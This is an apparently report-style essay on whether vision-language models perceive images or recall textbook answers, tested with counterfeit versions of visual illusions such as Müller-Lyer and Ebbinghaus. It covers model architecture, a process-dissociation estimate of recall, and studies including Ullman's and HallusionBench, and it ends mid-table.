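# Testing what vision models perceive with counterfeit and adversarial images

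## How image models answer, and what it would mean for them to perceive

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two lines of equal length, one with outward-pointing arrowheads at its ends and one with inward-pointing arrowheads. Most people judge the second line to be longer. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew a version in which the lines clearly differ in length. When asked which line is longer, an image model may still reply that they are equal, as they are in the original illusion.

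An error like this casts doubt on the model's correct answers too. A model can call the textbook lines equal because it compared their lengths, or because it recognised the figure and had learned the usual explanation. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with images such as familiar pictures with the decisive detail altered, or pictures optimised to mislead a particular network. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Other work concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one of a fixed set of labels.

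### From pixels to an answer

A VLM usually consists of a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) gives the exact sizes at each step for the later Qwen3.8.

The encoder first cuts a drawing 640 pixels wide and 480 high into 40 × 30 = 1,200 square patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch is a block of 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder multiplies this block by a matrix of learned weights to turn it into a vector.

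The vectors then pass through a vision transformer, a stack of attention layers. In each layer, the network updates every patch's vector with a weighted mix of the other patches' vectors, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. This lets the network combine information from distant parts of the image. For example, a shaft 320 pixels long crosses about 20 patches, so no single patch shows both ends.

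Finally, the connecting network merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one vector of 2,048 numbers, called a visual token. Each token represents 32 × 32 pixels, so the whole drawing becomes 300 tokens.

A language model works on sequences of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. Visual tokens have the same format, so they can go into the same sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives this fit as one reason why designers of VLMs like patch-based encoders. In the notation of *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), the input is

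[ṽ₁, …, ṽ_N, t₁, …, t_M],

where the ṽ are the visual tokens and the t are the tokens of the question. From this sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer a₁, …, a_K is the product of the steps:

P(answer | image, question) = ∏ P(aᵢ | ṽ, t, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁).

The model selects words such as "equal" or "red" for its answer in the same way it would in a conversation without pictures. The procedure doesn't require it to measure a line.

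Designs differ in how much of the picture they keep. Google's Gemma 3 takes an 896 × 896 pixel image, cuts it into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token covers 56 × 56 pixels. Gemma 3's successor, Gemma 4, has an adjustable limit of 70 to 1,120 visual tokens. Anthropic counts one token per 28 × 28 pixel patch for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* counts a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image as 32 × 32 patches, though that is a billing rule and may not match what happens inside the model.

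Some models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 cuts the image into patches of 48 × 48 pixels and feeds them to the language model after a single matrix multiplication, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). That step has 35 million parameters, compared with 550 million for the encoder it replaces. The early layers of the language model seem to do the encoder's work instead. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that the Gemma model's output depends strongly on the vectors at the image positions through layer 22, near the middle of the network. In Chameleon, another model of this general type, that dependence begins to weaken between layers 8 and 11.

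Compression loses detail, and this can happen before the language model receives the image. The AllSpark Team fitted linear decoders to reconstruct small regions of an image from Qwen3.8's vectors, using patterns of increasing fineness. From the final visual tokens, the decoders recovered half of the variance only up to 0.77 cycles per token, or stripes that repeat about every 42 pixels. The team also compared pairs of fine gratings in which the light and dark bars were swapped. After the first step of the encoder, the vectors for the two gratings pointed in very different directions (a cosine distance of 1.42). In the final tokens the distance was 0.07, so the language model received almost the same input for two patterns that differ at every bar.

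An image classifier is simpler. It also starts with pixels and a vision network, either a transformer or a convolutional network (which slides small learned filters across the image), but it takes no question and contains no language model. Its last layer computes a score sₖ for each label k on a fixed list and converts the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The most probable label is the answer. Researchers can't ask an ordinary classifier which of two lines is longer, so they have to infer from the labels it chooses which features of the image it relies on.

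### Two sources for one answer

A VLM's answer can draw on the visual tokens, which change with each image, and on the language model's weights, which stay fixed. The weights hold expectations from training, for instance that dogs have four legs or that the lines in a Müller-Lyer figure are equal. An expectation that a model has before it uses the image at hand is called a prior. Classifiers also have priors, but theirs are regularities in the labelled photographs they learned from, such as a texture that usually goes with a certain label.

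Many of a VLM's priors come from text. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out that language models memorise visual facts, such as the 50 stars and 13 stripes of the US flag, without any pictures. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested how far this goes in a large set of experiments, training language models on text alone and attaching a vision encoder afterwards. In one experiment, they trained sixteen models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text, and then gave all of them the same training with images. The models scored clearly differently on questions about images. Those that did best on the tasks that depend most on vision had trained on text heavy in reasoning (code, mathematics, academic writing) or in description of the visible world (arts, food).

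Han and colleagues use "visual prior" broadly to cover skills as well as expectations, and their results illustrate that priors mostly help. For example, the expectation that a dog has four legs is correct for nearly every dog in a photograph.

Some newer models learn from images and text together from the start. In the approach that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, the same weights process both kinds of data, while the training objective scores only the model's predictions of text. Such a model has no separate language module that contains the priors, but what comes in with the image is still distinct from what the model had already learned.

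An answer from a prior still depends on the image, because the model has to recognise the figure before it can give the answer associated with it. This makes the two sources harder to tell apart. In the opening example, the model uses the visual tokens to recognise a Müller-Lyer figure, the answer "equal" comes from the weights, and the lengths of the shafts don't affect the answer.

Both routes can occur in one model. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on new drawings of 25 illusions. When Watanabe reversed the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer figure, Sonnet's judgement of which line looks longer changed with them, so the answer depended on something in the drawing. In the Kanizsa triangle, by contrast, notched discs suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe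 turned the notches outward, which removes the effect for people, both models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100% of calls.

A model can also follow its prior despite contrary evidence it has just produced. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) describes a VLM with drawing tools that had to judge whether a line was straight in pictures resembling the Hering illusion, where straight lines seem to bow. The model placed a straight reference line in the right position, and the target line visibly curved away from it in the resulting image, but the model often still answered that the lines were straight. The paper's colour example is less convincing. The model sampled two greys one step apart on a scale of 256 and called them effectively the same, which many people would accept.

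Weak visual evidence and a strong prior can lead a model to the same mistake. One photograph in the test set of Vo and colleagues shows a sports shoe with four white stripes, in the style of a brand known for three. At the original size, the stripes fell within two visual tokens, and the model that the AllSpark Team tested counted three. When the team enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the stripes spread over eight tokens and the model counted four. The first answer looks like pure recall, but enlarging the photograph was enough to correct it. One example can't explain the results across a whole benchmark, and Vo and colleagues found that image size made little difference to accuracy across theirs. But they tested images only up to 1,152 pixels on the longer side, the size at which the model miscounted the shoe's stripes.

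### Why correct answers are not enough

The standard warning from psychology is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to read and calculate, tapping out its answers with a hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* reports that when experimenters showed the horse cards with numerals on them, it tapped the right number in 98% of trials when the questioner knew what was on the card, and in 8% when nobody present knew. With large blinders on, the horse was right in 89% of the trials in which it could see the questioner and 6% of those in which it could not. It was responding to a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head at the final tap. As far as Pfungst could tell, it never looked at the objects it was supposed to count. Hans could therefore score 98% without being able to read numerals at all, and the experimenters could show this only by changing the conditions.

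VLMs have shown gaps of a similar size. Vo and colleagues tested five leading models of 2025 on pictures of familiar things. All five scored 100% on the unaltered pictures, but they averaged 17% on altered versions.

### A working definition

In this report, a model perceives the property a user asks about to the extent that its answer changes when that property changes in the image and stays the same when only irrelevant features change. A model is recalling when its answer depends on which familiar kind of picture the image resembles, and stays the same when the property changes but the image still resembles that kind.

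Sensitivity measures how often a model's answer changes correctly between two images that differ in the queried property. Stability measures how often its answer stays the same between two images that differ only in irrelevant features. A model that calls every pair of lines equal has perfect stability and no sensitivity. A model that judges length by the arrowheads alone lacks stability, because its answer changes when the arrowheads are swapped and the shafts stay the same. A high score on one measure therefore proves little unless the other is also high.

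*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this definition. It altered the decisive property of classic illusions in graded steps and also varied features that should not matter, such as colour in an illusion of size. It counted a model as correct only if it answered both a question and its opposite correctly ("Are they the same?", "Are they different?"). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original figures and 4.45% on the altered ones. On plain versions without the parts that cause the illusion, its score fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, so the famous figure accounts for only some of the failure.

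The phrase "to the extent that" matters in the definition because perception can be partial. A model may detect a 30% difference in length between two lines but miss a 3% difference, and people also miss differences that are small enough. A model may also perceive length well and number badly.

Which features count as irrelevant depends on the question. When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time. When the prompt stated the true answer and then asked how the picture looked, Sonnet gave the illusion answer 87 to 89% of the time. The arrowheads are relevant only to the second question, so the same reply can count against a model on the first and in its favor on the second. The low figure for the first question does not establish that Sonnet compared the shafts, since "same" is also the textbook answer. Watanabe also tested lines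 that really differed in length by 10%, and Sonnet almost always judged them correctly, but those drawings had no arrowheads.

The definition concerns behaviour and leaves conscious experience aside, as Ullman did. A short program that counted the pixels along each shaft in a Müller-Lyer figure would meet the definition for length, though no one would suppose it had visual experiences. People looking at the classic figure fall somewhat short of the definition, because the arrowheads shift their judgement of length.

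## What a counterfeit stimulus is and what can be inferred from it

A counterfeit stimulus is an image that closely resembles a familiar kind of picture but lacks a property that kind usually has, so the well-known answer to a question about that property is wrong. A genuine stimulus is an ordinary picture of the same kind, for which the well-known answer is correct. Researchers need counterfeit stimuli to tell whether a model is perceiving the property or recalling the usual answer.

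The textbook Müller-Lyer figure is genuine because its shafts are equal, while Ullman's version with unequal shafts is a counterfeit. Ullman called such images "illusion-illusions", but the idea also works outside illusions. A picture of a five-legged dog looks much like any other picture of a dog, but answering that the dog has four legs is wrong.

### The two-by-two design

An image can have the familiar look, the key property, both, or neither. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the familiar look comes from the arrowheads, which are also the inducer, the part that causes the illusion. The key property is that the shafts are equal in length.

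| | Key property present: shafts equal | Key property absent: shafts clearly unequal |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar look present: arrowheads** | Genuine stimulus (the textbook figure) | Counterfeit stimulus |
| **Familiar look absent: no arrowheads** | Matched control: two plain lines of equal length | Matched control: two plain lines of unequal length |

Suppose the question is always "Are the two lines the same length?" A model that compares the lengths answers yes for both images with equal lines and no for both images with unequal lines. A model that recalls the textbook answer answers yes whenever there are arrowheads, but judges the plain lines correctly. A model that answers yes for every pair of lines matches the recalling model on both figures with arrowheads, so only the plain unequal lines distinguish the two. The plain equal lines are included to detect a model that answers no whenever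 there are no arrowheads.

Sun and colleagues filled all four cells by using both the original and the altered figures with and without the inducers. Ullman made one control for each figure, except for a drawing of an elephant with an unclear number of legs. The control for the Müller-Lyer figure showed lines of different lengths, which is the more useful choice if only one control is made.

The change in a counterfeit also has to be large enough for people to see. With arrowheads attached, a shaft that is only slightly longer than the other can still look equal or even shorter. People would get that image wrong too, so a model's error on it could come from a similar distortion. Ullman's shafts differ too much in length for the arrowheads to hide the difference.

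### What sets counterfeits apart from other test images

Unlike an ordinary illusion, a counterfeit doesn't mislead people about what is in front of them, because the lines look unequal and are unequal. This also makes answers about counterfeits easier to score, since the human-like answer is also the true one. On a classic illusion, it's unclear whether "the lines are equal" should count as a success, because it is true, or as a failure to see what people see. Ullman therefore scored answers to the classic figures by whether they were human-like, and accepted both a report of the illusory appearance and a statement that the picture is an illusion.

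Matched controls test the same visual question without the familiar look, but which images look familiar can depend on the model. Ullman intended the controls to be simple pictures with no trick, yet GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro described some of them as illusions. Ullman concluded that those controls were themselves illusion-illusions. That conclusion is reasonable when a model's reply mentions an illusion. But a researcher who reclassified every failed control as a counterfeit would never discover that a model simply sees badly.

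In a cue-conflict image, such as the outline of a cat filled with the texture of elephant skin, two cues point to different labels. Researchers use these images to find out which cue a model relies on, and there may be no single correct label. In a counterfeit, the picture conflicts with the associations the model learned in training, and the correct answer is the one that matches the picture.

Adversarial examples are images altered by optimisation to make a model err, usually with little visible change. The model's answer changes although the correct answer has not, which is a failure of stability. The error with a counterfeit is close to the reverse. It is a failure of sensitivity, in which the model gives the same answer even though the correct one has changed.

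Researchers can also ask the question without the image. *DISSECT* (2026), a diagnostic test of VLMs on scientific questions, divides a model's accuracy from text alone by its accuracy with text and image. A model that scores 40% without the images and 80% with them would get a ratio of 0.5. This ratio measures how much the wording reveals about the answer, but it can miss the recall that counterfeits are meant to reveal. The question "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" barely hints at the Müller-Lyer figure, so a model could do badly without the picture and still ignore the lengths of the lines when the picture is there.

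An ordinary picture of a duck is harder to classify. The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a head that people can see as either animal. Ullman paired it with a picture of a regular duck and asked whether the head was a rabbit's or a duck's. The second image is a genuine picture of a duck but a counterfeit duck-rabbit, because it isn't ambiguous. Ullman resolved this by counting a picture of a duck as a counterfeit only if it may evoke the illusion, which excludes most pictures of ducks.

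On this view, the same picture can be a counterfeit for one question and not for another. If the question were "Does this animal have a beak?", the well-known answer about the duck-rabbit would be irrelevant. The wording of a question can also evoke the duck-rabbit when the picture doesn't resemble it, and naming both a rabbit and a duck may be enough. A tester could check for this by asking that question about a photograph of a duck on a pond. If the model called the photograph ambiguous as well, the wording would probably be the cause.

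### From a wrong answer to recall

Suppose a model says that the shafts in a counterfeit Müller-Lyer figure are equal. The argument that it recalled this answer is:

1. The model gives the well-known answer to the genuine image.
2. The model gives the same answer to the counterfeit.
3. The model could have seen the difference between the two images.
4. The model understood the question.
5. Therefore, its answer to the counterfeit came from recall.

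This isn't a logical proof. The premises remove the main competing explanations, and each of them can be false in a particular experiment.

A correct answer to the genuine image shows that the model has the well-known answer available. If it called the textbook lines unequal, there would be little reason to trace its "equal" on the counterfeit to the textbook. The answer to the counterfeit must also be the well-known one to suggest bias. A model that counts six legs on a five-legged dog has miscounted without falling back on the expectation that dogs have four. Researchers can therefore report, alongside accuracy, a bias rate, which is the share of answers to counterfeits that match the well-known but wrong answer.

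It is harder to establish whether the model could have seen the difference. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) distinguishes perceptual failures from process failures, using e(I) for the evidence that a model extracts from an image I. In a perceptual failure, e(I) lacks the fact the answer depends on, while in a process failure, e(I) contains that fact but the answer doesn't follow from it. A model that can't resolve the ends of the shafts has a perceptual failure, so it would be unfair to attribute its answer to recall.

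In an intermediate case, a model can compare the shafts but never does, because it recognises the figure first. People can do this too. Ullman imagined someone who knows visual illusions, glances at a counterfeit, gives the textbook answer, and feels misled after a closer look. The premise requires only that the model *could* have seen the difference, so it covers this case.

Correct answers about plain unequal lines only partly support the premise, because arrowheads may make the ends of the shafts harder to locate. *DISSECT* instead has a model describe the image first and later answer the question with the help of its own description. If the model does better this way than when it answers directly, it was able to extract information that it had failed to use.

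A model can also misunderstand the question, for instance by taking "Which line is longer?" to be about how the lines look. A simpler misunderstanding appeared when Sun and colleagues asked pairs of opposite questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, gave the same reply to both questions in 46.82% of pairs. We can infer very little from such replies about what the model saw or remembered.

The argument so far applies only to the model's answer about the counterfeit. Ullman extends the doubt to the correct answer about the original, which assumes that the model handled both images in the same way. This is plausible when the images are nearly identical and the answers match, but a model could answer from memory on some occasions and from the image on others.

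### Estimating how often recall decides

Memory researchers had a similar problem. A person may correctly say that a word was on a list because they recollect seeing it or merely because it feels familiar. In 1991, the psychologist Larry Jacoby proposed a method called process dissociation to separate the two. It compares a condition in which both processes favour the same response with one in which they favour opposite responses (Balota, 2026, *Attention, memory and consciousness*).

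*Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe* describes the critical insight as adding test items similar to the studied ones, such as a word that people had studied in red rather than green. People had to say yes to the studied items and no to the similar ones, so a feeling of familiarity helped them on the studied items and hurt them on the similar ones. Counterfeits have the same role in tests of image models.

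Let r be the probability that recall decides the model's answer. Otherwise the model relies on the image, and it succeeds with probability p. On a genuine image recall gives the right answer, so the model's accuracy is

G = r + (1 − r)p.

On a counterfeit recall gives the wrong answer, so the model is right only when it relies on the image and succeeds:

C = (1 − r)p.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

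r = G − C, and then p = C / (1 − r).

For example, if a model answers correctly on 92 of 100 genuine images and 32 of 100 counterfeits, then r = 0.92 − 0.32 = 0.60, and p = 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80. In each set, the model gave 60 answers from recall and 40 from the image, and 32 of those 40 were correct. So 60 of its 92 correct answers on the genuine images, or about two thirds, came from recall.

The subtraction works only if p is the same for genuine and counterfeit images. If the two values are p_G and p_C, then

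G − C = r + (1 − r)(p_G − p_C).

A model that never recalls anything, but correctly judges 90% of equal lines and 50% of unequal lines, would have a gap of 0.40. The simple formula would give this model 40% recall.

The method also assumes that the model isn't biased towards either answer. If it guesses evenly between "same" and "different" whenever it can't tell, lucky guesses raise p equally in both cells and don't affect r. If it leans towards "same", the guesses raise accuracy on genuine images and lower it on counterfeits. A model that always answers "same" has G = 1 and C = 0, so the formula gives r = 1 even if the model has never encountered the Müller-Lyer illusion.

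The matched controls allow a rough correction for both problems. Let d be the accuracy on plain equal lines minus accuracy on plain unequal lines. If this difference is the same with arrowheads, then r = (G − C − d) / (1 − d).

The correction can be substantial. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5's accuracy fell 87 points from the original illusions to the altered ones, so simple subtraction gives r = 0.87. On the plain controls it fell 44 points, so d = 0.44 and the corrected value is 0.77. These estimates are approximate because the scores require correct answers to two opposite questions, whereas the equations describe single answers, and because removing the inducers may change how hard the comparison is. The estimated share of recall is still large after the correction. Sun and colleagues compare the two drops as a ratio, which they call the illusion multiplier.

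The formula also requires recall to be equally likely on both kinds of image, but altering a figure may make it less recognisable. If recall decided 60% of answers to genuine images but only 30% of answers to counterfeits, with p = 0.80 in both, the scores would be 92% and 56%. The formula would give r = 0.36, which is too low for the genuine images and too high for the counterfeits.

### Which process comes first

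The equations above assume that recall acts first and the model relies on the image only if recall doesn't decide. Jacoby's original version has the opposite order. Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, used it to study words that people might not have noticed. They briefly flashed a word such as "elastic" and then showed its first letters, "ela". People were told to complete the letters with the flashed word if they could in one condition, and to avoid it in the other. Those who had consciously seen the word could follow either instruction, while unconscious perception made the word more likely in both conditions. The difference between how often people gave the flashed word in the two conditions therefore estimated conscious perception.

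For an image model, this order means trying to perceive first and falling back on recall when perception fails. The imaginary model gave the well-known answer to 92% of genuine images. If all its errors on counterfeits were the well-known answer, it gave that answer to 68% of them. Perception would then succeed in 0.92 − 0.68 = 24% of cases, and in the remaining 76% the model would give the well-known answer about nine times out of ten. The two scores therefore imply poor perception under this order, whereas under the other order they imply good perception that the model often doesn't use.

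Conrey, Sherman and colleagues (2005), in *Separating Multiple Processes in Implicit Social Cognition*, explain when each order is suitable. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, such as "red" printed in blue. They can easily see the colour, but the habit of reading interferes. This task suits the version in which the automatic process acts first, which D. Stephen Lindsay and Jacoby proposed in 1994. VLMs may need both versions. The model that drew a correct reference line and still called a curved line straight resembles a person in the Stroop task. The model that counted three stripes on a shoe until the photograph was enlarged seems to have relied on its expectation because it couldn't see well enough.

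Accuracy on genuine and counterfeit images often can't show which process acts first. Miles, Brett and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Models of Cognition and Action*, worked out when the two versions fit the same data equally well. If the automatic process acts first and the controlled one succeeds at least half the time, the version in which the controlled process acts first can always match the results. The imaginary model, with p = 0.80, falls in this range.

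The matched controls could also help show whether recall or perception acts first. If recall acts first, the model should judge about 80% of plain unequal lines correctly, since there is no famous figure to recall. If perception acts first and succeeds only 24% of the time, the model would get only 62% right even if it guessed on the rest. This comparison assumes that removing the arrowheads doesn't make the lines easier to judge.

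Another check is to change something that should affect only one of the two processes. Balota describes how Lindsay and Jacoby did this with the Stroop task. When they made most of the words conflict with their ink colours, the estimated influence of word reading fell from 0.56 to 0.30, while the estimate for colour naming changed little, from 0.84 to 0.88. For an image model, enlarging the difference between the shafts should raise p and leave r about the same, as long as the figure stays equally recognisable. If r changed a lot, the equations would describe the model poorly.

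Even a sound estimate of r can't show whether a model has the prior. As Conrey and colleagues point out, the Stroop version can't distinguish a child who hasn't learned to read from an adult who reads the word and suppresses it. Similarly, r would be zero both for a model that had never learned about the Müller-Lyer illusion and for one that recognised the figure but still compared the lines.

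## Images that look like illusions but are not

The first tests with counterfeit illusions were too small for estimates of this kind. They were designed to show that the error happens at all.

Mishra (2024), in *When Truth Doesn't Matter*, tested Anthropic's Claude on a few such images after seeing Alec Couros do something similar with ChatGPT. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Mishra drew a version in which the circle surrounded by small ones really was larger. Claude replied that the two central circles were exactly the same size and explained the illusion. Given two unequal circles with nothing around them, it picked the larger one, but when Mishra showed it the altered figure again in the same chat, it again said the circles were the same size.

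Claude's reply to a fake Ponzo figure was stranger. The original illusion has two equal horizontal lines between two converging ones, and the upper horizontal line looks longer. Mishra drew the upper line far shorter than the lower one. Claude said that the lower line was longer, relative to the upper, than in the previous picture, but still called the two equal. Some information about the lengths evidently affected the reply without changing its conclusion. When asked if it was sure, Claude conceded that the lower line was physically longer. This correction is weak evidence that Claude had read the image better, because similar pressure made it change its answer several times when asked which of two triangles could exist in three dimensions.

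### Ullman's ten figures

In December 2024, Ullman turned the idea into an experiment with ten well-known figures.

| Figure | Effect on people | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer | Equal shafts look unequal | Which line is longer? |
| Grid | Grey blobs seem to appear where white lines cross | Are there small grey squares? |
| Duck-rabbit | The head can be either animal | Is it a rabbit or a duck? |
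| Ebbinghaus | Equal circles look unequal | Which circle is bigger? |
| Checker shadow | Two equally bright squares look light and dark, because one lies in a shadow | Which square is brighter? |
| Impossible elephant | The number of legs is unclear | How many legs are there? |
| Kanizsa | Separate fragments suggest a whole triangle | How many triangles are there? |
| Café wall | Straight lines over a checkerboard pattern look bent | Are the lines crooked or straight? |
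| Cornsweet edge | A gradient between two areas makes them seem to differ in brightness | Which block is brighter? |
| Confetti | Circles of one hue seem to have different colours | What colour are the circles? |

In the counterfeits, the grid had real grey blobs, the lines really were crooked, and the elephant was an ordinary elephant. The set had 29 images: ten originals, ten counterfeits and nine controls.

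Ullman showed these images to eight models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro were the leading commercial models of the time, and the other five (miniGPT, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP, BLIP2 and LLaVA-1.5) were smaller open models. Ullman asked about each image twice, once with the plain question and once with the words "In the following visual illusion" before the question.

A human-like answer scored 1 and any other answer scored 0. On the classic figures, a model got credit for either reporting the illusory appearance or recognising the illusion. Ullman called this scoring lenient and accepted that it would overstate the models' performance. It also gives the same score to a model that is really misled by the figure and one that repeats a textbook description of the illusion.

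### Four possible patterns

Before giving the results, Ullman described four patterns that they could follow:

| Pattern | Classic figure | Counterfeit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fooled by the counterfeit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Objective | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The objective model scores 0 because its answer is that the textbook lines are equal, with no mention of an illusion. The human-like row is an assumption, since Ullman tested no people and set their scores to 1 by definition.

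A flat model gives the same answer whatever the picture shows. In the Müller-Lyer set, the blue line looks longer in the classic figure and really is longer in the counterfeit and the control, so "blue" is the human-like answer to all three. A model that always answers "blue" scores 1, 1, 1, and a model that always answers "red" scores 0, 0, 0. A flat model can therefore match the human answers perfectly on any single set, but if its fixed answers are unrelated to the pictures, it will match them on only about half of the sets and average 0.5 in every column.

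The value of 0.5 is approximate because it assumes two equally likely answers. A fixed reply to "How many legs does this elephant have?" could score much lower, and a model that calls every pair of lines equal would score 0 on all three Müller-Lyer images. Chance also matters with so few figures. A model that guessed one fixed answer for each of ten two-way questions would average between 0.3 and 0.7 about nine times in ten, so small differences between models in this experiment mean little.

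### What the models answered

None of the eight models matched the human-like pattern. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the classic figures as illusions, but they also reported most of the counterfeits as illusions. Some of the five smaller models did better than these three on counterfeits, but Ullman judged their behaviour closer to flat because they did poorly on all types of image.

The three leading models performed much worse when the words "In the following visual illusion" were added to the questions. They reported all or nearly all of the counterfeits as illusions, and their scores on the controls also fell sharply. The smaller models hardly changed. The added words are false for a counterfeit, so a model that accepts the user's description would fail even if it had no memory of the famous figure. The evidence for recall therefore comes from the questions without those words.

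Even with the plain questions, the three leading models didn't quite fit the second pattern, because they also reported illusions in some of the controls. Ullman gives examples from the questions about crooked lines, the brighter block and the brighter square. The smaller models simply got many controls wrong. As with the duck-rabbit, the question may be enough to suggest a trick, since people seldom ask whether lines are crooked or straight unless there is a catch.

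These eight models are now obsolete, but newer models still make a narrower version of the error on controls. The Fraser spiral is a set of circles that looks like a spiral. In 2026, Watanabe removed the twist that creates this illusion, and both Claude models still called the figure a spiral. They also reported movement or shimmer in a version of the Ouchi pattern that looks still to people. The models gave each of these answers in at least 94% of calls.

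### Matching to training images

Ullman took the failures to mean that the models were probably matching each picture, at a low level, to similar ones from their training, and that their human-sounding answers about the classic figures came from the same process. Ullman drew a parallel with a well-known text puzzle, in which a farmer must ferry a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river in a boat too small to carry them all at once. If the boat has room for all three, one trip is enough, but many language models of the time still gave the solution with several trips.

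The experiment didn't measure what the models had memorised, so this reading was a plausible guess. Two later studies provide relevant evidence. One, *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), includes a test of which figures models can name. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa figures in 20 of 20 trials each, but neither ever named the much less famous Watanabe illusion. This confirms that such models are familiar with the classic figures, as they must be to recall them, but it doesn't show that familiarity causes the errors.

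Riddles provide better evidence. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) applied Ullman's method to text, using 30 riddles and 30 altered versions with no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People did better on the altered versions, averaging 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the genuine riddles.

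Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general weakness at reasoning would not produce both effects. Nobody has run the same check on the images in Ullman's set, and the nine models answered without extended reasoning, so the result supports a memorisation explanation for pictures only by analogy.

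Ullman acknowledged that the study covered only a handful of illusions and models at one point in time, and that it aimed to show that the phenomenon exists without mapping its extent. The failures on controls were unexpected, and the study did not determine which simple pictures a model will mistake for an illusion.

### Why one score can't separate two failures

An earlier benchmark, *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), included altered illusions, but only as controls. It has 346 images and 1,129 yes-or-no questions on subjects from maps to cartoons. The part on illusions has 72 questions about original figures, which test whether models fall for illusions, and 72 about edited versions.

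Ullman objected that a low score on this part could come from failing on the illusions or from failing on the altered versions. For example, Guan and colleagues asked two models whether the top line in the Müller-Lyer figure is longer than the bottom line. The correct answer is "no" for the original and "yes" for the altered version, which has a longer top line. OpenAI's GPT-4V answered "no" to both, mentioning a possible illusion each time, so it was right only on the original. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to both and was right only on the altered version. If both models had answered this way across the whole part, each would have scored 72 out of 144, GPT-4V by always giving the textbook answer and LLaVA-1.5 by always reporting a difference.

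A stricter measure in the benchmark counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V did this for 31.42% of questions across all subjects. Either kind of failure makes the model lose credit for the question, so the score doesn't show which one occurred.

Guan and colleagues sorted the benchmark's failures by cause, using a decision tree. If a model is right about the original image and gives the same, now wrong, answer about the edited one, the failure counts as "language hallucination", meaning an answer from memory. If the model is wrong about the original, or changes its answer and is still wrong, the failure counts as "visual illusion", which here means misreading the image rather than experiencing an illusion as people do. By this method, 21.86% of GPT-4V's failures were language hallucination and 46.17% were visual illusion,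 with the rest mixed or uncertain. These shares pool every subject in the benchmark, so they don't show how failures on the illusion questions divide between the two.

The individual replies are much like Ullman's results. When Guan and colleagues drew real grey points at the crossings of a grid, GPT-4V denied that there were any and explained the Hermann grid illusion. Some of the questions were leading. One described both the original and the edited image as "the famous Chubb illusion", much like the added words in Ullman's second prompt.

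Yes-or-no questions can also hide an error. One question was whether the right grey box was larger than the left. The boxes are the same size in the original image and the right one is smaller in the edited version, so "no" is correct for both. GPT-4V answered "no" for the edited image, but its stated reason was that the boxes appeared to be the same size.

### Actual and apparent features

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked separately about each figure's actual and apparent features, since "Which circle is bigger?" can refer to either. In the classic Ebbinghaus figure, the circles are the same size but the left one appears bigger. In the counterfeit, the left circle is bigger and also appears bigger. Only the answer about actual size changes, so a model that recalls the answers for the classic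 figure should get that question wrong.

The final set covered 14 types of illusion with 112 images: 28 genuine, 28 counterfeit and 56 controls without inducers. Half of the controls had the property of the genuine figures, and half had that of the counterfeits. Answers came from a fixed list of three options, so nobody had to interpret free text. Shinozaki and colleagues also showed a selection of the images to 52 people. Only 28.9% of them saw a difference in length in the Ponzo figure, so the team dropped it.

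On the genuine figures, two versions of LLaVA-NeXT got both answers right at most 10.7% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did far better, so only they were tested on the counterfeits. The table gives their results with the plain prompt and, for people, the share of images on which the most common answers were both right.

| Both answers right | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 75.0% (21 of 28) | 60.7% (17 of 28) | 62.5% |
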